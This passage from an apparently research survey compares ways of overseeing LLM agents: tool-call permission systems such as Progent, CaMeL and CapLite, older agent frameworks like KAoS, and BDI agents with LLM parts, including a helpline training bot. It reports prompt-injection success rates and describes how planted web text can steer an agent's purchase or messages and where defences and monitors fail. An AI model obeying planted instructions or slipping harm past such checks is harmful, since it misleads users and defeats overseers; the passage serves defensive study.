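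*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

so that every call they allow was already allowed. A solver, a program that works out whether logical conditions can be true together, checks this for each tool. An organisation can add fixed rules that take priority over the LLM's, for instance to forbid all transfers of customer data.

With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% with little effect on task completion, even though the test automatically approved every change that widened the agent's permissions. When a person reviewed the permissions, no attack succeeded. About 6% of permission changes needed approval, few enough that a person might read them.

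Xu and colleagues got worse results with their 15 mostly small models. With Progent, attacks succeeded in 4.9% of cases and the agents completed 43.8% of the tasks, down from 59.4% without a defence. Among the Qwen3 models, the attack success rate rose from 3.0% for the smallest to 14.2% for the largest, partly because the larger models followed planted instructions more readily in the first place.

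Xu and colleagues point out that when an LLM writes a faulty CaMeL program, the task usually fails, but when it writes faulty permissions, an attack may get through. Their own system, CapLite, takes its rules from the tools' schemas and lets the agent write to a recipient only if the user's request states the address or the user confirms it, so it would have to ask about Bob's address every time. No attack succeeded in 13,935 attempts, but the agents completed only 28.1% of the tasks.

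### KAoS: policies for other people's agents

The practice of keeping rules outside the agent predates LLMs. Bradshaw's *KAoS* describes an agent framework that Boeing and Seattle University developed in the 1990s. A Domain Manager controlled which agents could join a group of machines, according to policies set by an administrator. KAoS left an agent's reasoning to its designer and required only that the agent could hold a proper conversation about its services. KAoS is therefore a closer precedent for governing LLM agents than TRAC, whose rules relied on the structure of a BDI agent.

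KAoS also had conversation policies, which set which messages could follow which. Under one policy, an agent that accepted a request had to send an explicit promise, and if it later decided not to keep the promise, it had to say so. The code for these policies was part of the basic agent that every developer started from.

Later versions of KAoS added policies that permitted, forbade or required actions. CaMeL and Progent can permit and forbid, since they allow or deny calls that the agent proposes. Neither can make an agent take an action it hasn't proposed, such as telling the manager that it failed to reach her colleague. AgentSpec can do this in a limited way, with a rule that runs a fixed action when the agent finishes. CaMeLoT can reject a program that omits a required action. Requirements are harder to enforce than bans, because a host can always refuse to run a call but can't ensure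 that a required one succeeds, for example when the mail server is down.

### Harm that looks like permitted work

Rules on tool calls work best when the harm is visible in the call itself, such as an unknown recipient, a payment over the limit or a command that deletes files. With CaMeL's tags, the rules can also catch an address that came from the wrong source, and with CaMeLoT, they can catch a missing or misplaced step.

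They are much weaker at controlling what a message says. CapLite controls who receives an email but not its content, so planted text could still lead the agent to give Bob false information. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent likewise can't control what the agent tells its own user, because an answer isn't a tool call. Shi and colleagues add that Progent can't stop harm that stays within the permissions a task needs. If the manager asks the agent to buy a projector, text on a seller's web page may lead it to choose a poor one, and the purchase looks the same as a good one.

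A check on where data came from can also accept data from the wrong source. CaMeLoT treats any value that the privileged LLM writes into the program as trusted. If the LLM invents an address for Bob, the address passes the check, although nobody supplied it. The design guards against text from outside but protects less when the planner itself is mistaken or pursuing some other aim.

Nikolaou and colleagues tried to check the program against the user's request as well as the general policies. An LLM picks requirements from a fixed list of forms, such as "the agent must call this tool" or "only these side effects are allowed", and ordinary code turns them into formulas for the model checker. This check can detect that a program never sends the document, but it would pass a program that sends it for a bad reason.

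CaMeL and Progent both assume that the user's request is honest, but the user may have a bad reason too. An employee might ask the agent to email him a summary of the colleague's calendar for the past month. He may be taking over her projects or keeping track of where she goes, and the tools, arguments and sources are the same in both cases. An administrator could forbid all such summaries, but that would also block the handover. Requiring a stated reason instead would give an investigator something to check later, though the employee could lie.

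## LLMs inside BDI agents

CaMeL and AgentSpec check what an LLM proposes, but the LLM still decides how to do the task. Other designs leave that decision to a BDI interpreter and give the LLM a limited job, such as translating messages, judging whether a plan applies, writing a missing plan or choosing among existing ones. The agent still stores its goals, plans and intentions as data that an overseer can read, although an LLM now supplies some of it.

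### Translating between people and agents

In *Let Me Talk to You!*, Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando describe ChatBDI, which lets people talk to Jason agents in ordinary language without changing the agents' source code. While the agents run, a translator agent sends them a few extra plans that let them report their vocabulary and plan library, and reply that they did not understand a message.

Suppose the manager types "The meeting is now at 4:00."

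1. ChatBDI collects the agent's beliefs and the triggers and conditions of its plans.
2. It looks for the entry closest in meaning to her sentence, using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. If nothing is close enough, it says that it did not understand.
3. An LLM decides whether the sentence is a statement, a question or a request, and rewrites the closest entry to fit. For example, `time(meeting, 3)` becomes `time(meeting, 4)`.
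4. The agent receives the result as an ordinary message from another agent.

The interpreter then works as usual, so an overseer can trace every later choice to a stored belief. But if the LLM mistakenly writes `time(meeting, 5)`, the agent will announce the wrong time, and the faulty belief will look like any other. Jason labels a belief with the agent it came from, but the label doesn't show whether the translation was right.

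Such errors were common when Gatti and colleagues tested small models on a laptop, with 229 sentences from ten domains. On average, ChatBDI found the right entry for 82.9% of sentences, the right type of message for 63.6% and exactly the right content for 25.2%. It got both type and content right for only 17.5%. The best models reached over 90% on type and 45% on content, and larger ones would probably do better. Some errors were only wrong capital letters or quotation marks, which ordinary software could repair, but others were hard to spot. A mistake about the type can give the agent an unfounded belief. For example, if the LLM takes "Tell me whether the meeting has moved" for a statement, the agent may store the belief that it has moved.

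A developer could show the manager the translated message before the agent receives it, and keep her original sentence in the log. A fixed template would be safer for displaying the message than a second LLM translation, which might hide a mistake in the first.

ChatBDI also makes plans easier to read. If a user asks how an agent handles an event, ChatBDI fetches the plan and an LLM describes it in English. The description may be wrong, but the overseer can compare it with the plan the interpreter will run. However, the mechanism that teaches agents to report their plans can also put new plans into a running agent. Gatti and colleagues acknowledge this security risk and suggest access controls.

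A narrower vocabulary makes translation easier to check. Gatti and colleagues mention a robot built by Frering and colleagues that accepts only one command, `goto(X, Y)`. A program can check the two coordinates against a map of permitted places, whatever sentence they were translated from.

### Plans in ordinary language

*BDI Agents in Natural Language Environments* (Ichida, Meneguzzi and Cardoso, 2024) presents NatBDI, which was designed partly for developers who are not AI specialists. Its plans are written in a restricted form of English. The agent uses a language model to judge whether a plan's condition follows from its beliefs. If no plan applies, the agent can fall back on behaviour it has learned by trial and error.

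Suppose a plan's condition is "the colleague can take a call" and the agent believes "she is alone at her desk". Jason would find no match, because the symbols differ. NatBDI's model might match them, so the programmer doesn't have to foresee every wording. An overseer can still read the plan and the belief, but no written rule determines whether the belief satisfies the condition. The overseer can test the model on a list of such pairs, which is a much smaller job than testing an LLM that may write any tool call.

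Bădică and colleagues suggest that plans written in ordinary language could make agents more transparent and reduce retraining when a plan changes. They also warn that running an LLM takes time and computing power, which could be a problem for agents that must respond quickly.

### Writing a plan for an unmet goal

In *Exploiting GenAI for Plan Generation in BDI Agents*, Ciatto, Aguzzi and colleagues use an LLM to generate plans when an agent has a goal but no plan for it. The agent's software sends the LLM the agent's goal, beliefs and available actions, with a short English description of each. The LLM replies in a fixed format, and ordinary code turns the reply into plans.

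In their example, an agent on a grid has to reach home but can see only the squares next to it. In slightly simplified notation, a good answer would be:

```
+!reach(Obj) : there_is(Obj, here).

+!reach(Obj) : there_is(Obj, Dir)
   <- move(Dir).

+!reach(Obj) : not there_is(Obj, _)
   <- ?random_free_dir(Dir);
      move(Dir);
      !reach(Obj).
```

If the agent is already at the object, it has nothing to do. If the object is next to the agent, the agent moves there. Otherwise, the agent moves in a random free direction and tries again. The agent doesn't yet have a plan for picking that direction, so it asks the LLM for one.

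Anyone who reads these plans before they run can find a weakness in the last one. It sets no limit on attempts, so if walls surround the object, the agent will wander forever. A reviewer could add a limit. The reviewer also knows that the agent can only take actions on its list, because the LLM may invent goals and beliefs but not actions.

But someone has to add a review step. In the version Ciatto and colleagues tested, the interpreter automatically requests a plan when none applies, then continues as if the plan had always been in the library. A developer could hold new plans in a separate list until a person or a model checker approved them. Unlike CaMeL's programs, these plans stay in the library, so a single review can cover many uses, but any error it misses can recur.

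Four models each attempted the grid task five times. GPT-4.1 succeeded in all five runs, Claude 3.7 in three, DeepSeek V3 in two and Gemini 2.5 Pro in one. Gemini wrote the largest number of general plans, which use variables in place of fixed values, but plans that looked reusable often didn't work. GPT-4.1 misused one of the agent's existing goals about once per run, which an overseer who checked only whether the agent got home would have missed.

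### Choosing among existing plans

Researchers used machine learning to choose plans long before LLMs. Agiollo and Omicini describe agents that used decision trees to estimate whether a plan would succeed, and updated the trees with experience. A person can trace a small tree's choice branch by branch, but can't trace an LLM's choice that way. But if the LLM may choose only among plans that a person has approved and whose conditions are true, its worst possible mistake is choosing the wrong one.

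Collier, Beaumont and Ciortea (2026), in *astra-langchain4j*, connected LLMs to ASTRA, a programming language for BDI agents, and tried leaving single decisions to an LLM. In tic-tac-toe, the LLM chose the moves while ordinary plans ran the rest of the game. It consistently lost to a program that took the first free square, and it sometimes chose a square that was already taken.

They then added a second prompt to review each move. The reviewer sometimes rejected a move that would have stopped the opponent from winning, and sometimes rejected every available move. Another version first asked the LLM whether it was in danger of losing. At one point this version consistently beat the simple program, but it started losing again when the team reran the same code on another day.

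In a block-stacking task, the LLM did badly when it chose one action at a time. It could write a complete sequence for the tower a, b, c, but failed on b, a, d. Collier and colleagues ran these trials informally with GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which are several generations old, and don't report how many games they ran. The results are weak evidence of how well current models play, but a model could still make an invalid choice, and one line of ordinary code can check whether a square is free.

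The team needed only a few lines of code to connect an LLM. The ASTRA library can insert selected beliefs into a prompt, so anyone reading a log of the prompts could see which beliefs the LLM received. The team also used FIPA's request protocol from the 1990s to rebuild a popular LLM demonstration in which four assistants plan a trip in a fixed order. They concluded that many such designs don't need several agents, because one agent with a few plans could do the same work.

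| The LLM's job | What an overseer can still read or change | What she could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Translate messages | Beliefs, goals, plans and intentions | A belief with the right form and the wrong content |
| Judge whether a plan applies | The plan, the beliefs and the result | A wrong judgement that no written rule explains |
| Write plans | Each new plan, if the developer adds a review, and the list of possible actions | A plan that works but misuses a goal |
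| Choose among plans | The candidates and the one selected | The reason for the choice |

In all four cases, the interpreter still stores the agent's intentions and can drop them, and the software that performs an action can still refuse it.

### A virtual child for training helpline volunteers

The fullest test of a hybrid with users comes from the Netherlands, where the children's helpline De Kindertelefoon trained more than 340 new volunteers in 2023. Volunteers usually practise with a colleague who plays a child, which takes a lot of staff time. In *Controlled Yet Natural*, Al Owayyed, Denga and Brinkman (2025) added an LLM to Lilobot, a BDI agent that plays a child being bullied at school.

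Trainees should build rapport, clarify the child's story, set a goal for the conversation, work towards it and then wrap up. Lilobot may leave if they don't follow these phases. If a trainee asks "How does that make you feel?", the original version recognises a question about feelings, strengthens the child's belief that the trainee can be trusted, and picks one of four prepared replies. If it doesn't recognise the message, it gives a stock reply based on the child's current desire, such as "I want you to call my school." Users complained that it misunderstood complex sentences and its replies lacked variety.

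The new version uses an LLM in three places:

- To understand a message, the software finds the most similar of more than 2,000 labelled examples, and the LLM uses them to choose a category or answer "unknown".
- To reply to a message it has recognised, the LLM gets the child's character, the current goal from the BDI model and the four prepared replies, and writes something similar.
- If the category is unknown, the LLM writes a reply without prepared examples. Al Owayyed and colleagues call this the bypass.

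They first compared the LLM's output with the original system's. In 12 messages containing 14 categories, the LLM found all 14, the original system found 12, and the median of four human coders was 13. The coders also rated 24 replies on a scale from 1 to 7. The LLM's replies averaged 6.30 and the prepared replies 6.28, but the coders agreed poorly with one another.

In the main experiment, 37 people recruited online used each version for 15 minutes, in random order. Both versions took 15 to 25 seconds to reply, so speed did not favour either. Participants rated each version on a scale from −3 to +3. The last column gives the estimated probability that the LLM version really scores higher.

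| Measure | Original | With LLM | Probability that the LLM version is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like behaviour | 0.35 | 0.79 | 97.5% |
| Natural behaviour | −0.19 | 0.14 | 90.5% |
| Engagement | 1.84 | 2.01 | 84.5% |
| Attitude towards the child | 0.13 | 0.86 | 98.8% |
| Overall experience | −0.02 | 0.46 | 99.1% |

Of the 37 participants, 26 said they preferred the LLM version of the child. The evidence that it was more engaging is weaker, because the 95% interval for the difference, −0.15 to 0.47, includes zero. Both versions scored high on engagement, perhaps because people find it absorbing to help a distressed child, and this left little room for a difference.

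The experiment is decent evidence that an LLM made this BDI agent more pleasant to talk to. It did not measure whether people became better counsellors, and the participants were not helpline volunteers. It also did not test an LLM without the BDI model, so it can't show how much control the BDI model added.

The bypass also weakens oversight. When the LLM doesn't recognise a message, its reply goes straight to the trainee without the usual update to the child's beliefs. The child could say "I trust you now" while the stored belief about trust stays low. A trainer who inspected only the beliefs would misunderstand the conversation, so she would also need a log that marked each bypass.

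### Where researchers have done least

Agiollo and Omicini's survey covers 98 papers on machine learning in BDI agents or similar designs. Of these, 81 deal with planning, belief representation, or both. Only seven deal with belief revision, the step that should resolve contradictions, and most of those just turn new input into beliefs. If ChatBDI adds `time(meeting, 5)` to an agent that already believes the meeting is at four, some part of the agent has to detect the conflict and decide which belief to keep.

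When filtering intentions, an agent should reject goals that are unrealistic or conflict with its commitments. The survey found only three papers on this step, and none that explicitly used machine learning to generate the options being filtered. Agiollo and Omicini suggest having a model propose options and symbolic rules check them. They also point out that most LLM-written plans are plain text, which is hard to verify, and that only 25 of the 98 systems could update their models after deployment.

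Most of these gaps are at the steps where an agent should catch a mistake before acting on it. Agiollo and Omicini think researchers may have avoided these steps because the steps need reliable, checkable output, which current models don't guarantee.

### Should developers bring back explicit structure?

Dignum and Dignum (2025), in *Agentifying Agentic AI*, propose starting with a traditional agent and letting an LLM handle the practical details of complex actions, while the agent checks the results. They argue that traditional agents were controllable but limited, while LLM agents can decide in any situation but sometimes do something unexpected and harmful. They consider a bad action worse than no action in many systems. An agent that gets stuck can ask its user, but other agents may build on a bad action for many steps before anyone notices, and somebody then has to work out what to undo.

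One of their examples shows what a formal protocol can add. A person who wants to avoid a visitor has his assistant ask the host's assistant when the visitor will arrive, but he wants an answer only if the host's assistant already knows. If the host's assistant is an LLM, it might try to help by asking the visitor, and mention who wanted to know. Older agents could use different message types for "tell me if you know" and "find out for me".

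Botti, in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (2025), asks whether the field is reinventing the wheel, and La Malfa and colleagues have also called for LLM developers to draw on earlier work on multi-agent systems. *Institutional AI* (2026) builds on earlier work on "electronic institutions", in which designers specify roles and rules, and separate software stands between the agents, enforces the rules and penalises violations. This approach doesn't depend on reading an agent's goals, so, like KAoS, it can work with agents whose internal workings nobody understands.

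Dignum and Dignum want agents to be able to recognise norms and when breaking them is justified, instead of treating norms only as hard limits. Most people accept, for example, that a man may speed when his partner is about to give birth. Allowing justified violations makes their proposal more realistic but harder to enforce, because a program that blocks every violation would block the justified ones too.

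The reasons the older systems faded are also arguments against reviving these structures. People had to write down everything the agents knew, and few office jobs have a manual like the shuttle's. Lilobot had more than 2,000 labelled examples for a single kind of conversation and still misunderstood people. Shared protocols didn't remove the need for agreement, as Singh's complaint about incompatible agents showed. LLMs can read tools and messages that their developers never standardised, which made much of that work unnecessary. Dignum and Dignum themselves accept that the older agents lacked flexibility and that their research community failed to communicate its results.

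On this view, structure also goes out of date quickly. A developer who wrote game rules to work around the weaknesses of GPT-4o mini would now be maintaining code that a better model might not need. It would make more sense to train models to behave well in situations nobody has listed, and to monitor what they do. An automated monitor can already outperform a person at a well-defined checkpoint, as Claude Code's classifier did in Anthropic's study. If an LLM fills in the beliefs and writes the plans, a BDI structure may also look more reliable than it is.

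This is a strong argument against writing everything by hand, but a weaker one against keeping some decisions explicit. The same classifier also misses some dangerous actions, and there is no written rule that would let anyone predict which ones. Dignum and Dignum also note that a traditional agent costs almost nothing to run, whereas calls to a commercial LLM can add up to hundreds of dollars a month. They support their case mainly with examples rather than experiments.

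Explicit rules work best when somebody can list the important decisions in advance. A helpline can specify the phases of a good conversation, and a company can specify who may approve a payment. Such a rule takes little effort, and an overseer can check it. Nobody can list everything a general assistant might need to do, so training and monitoring have to cover whatever the rules leave out.

Direct comparisons are few and small. The helpline study compared a BDI agent with and without an LLM, using 37 people. Ciatto and colleagues compared 20 sets of generated plans with an expert's plans on one grid. Collier and colleagues set LLM players against a very simple program in an unreported number of games. None measured whether an overseer could stop more bad decisions with a hybrid than with an ordinary LLM agent. A direct test would give both agents the same office tasks, plant some errors,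 and measure how many the overseers caught in time and how much useful work each agent finished.
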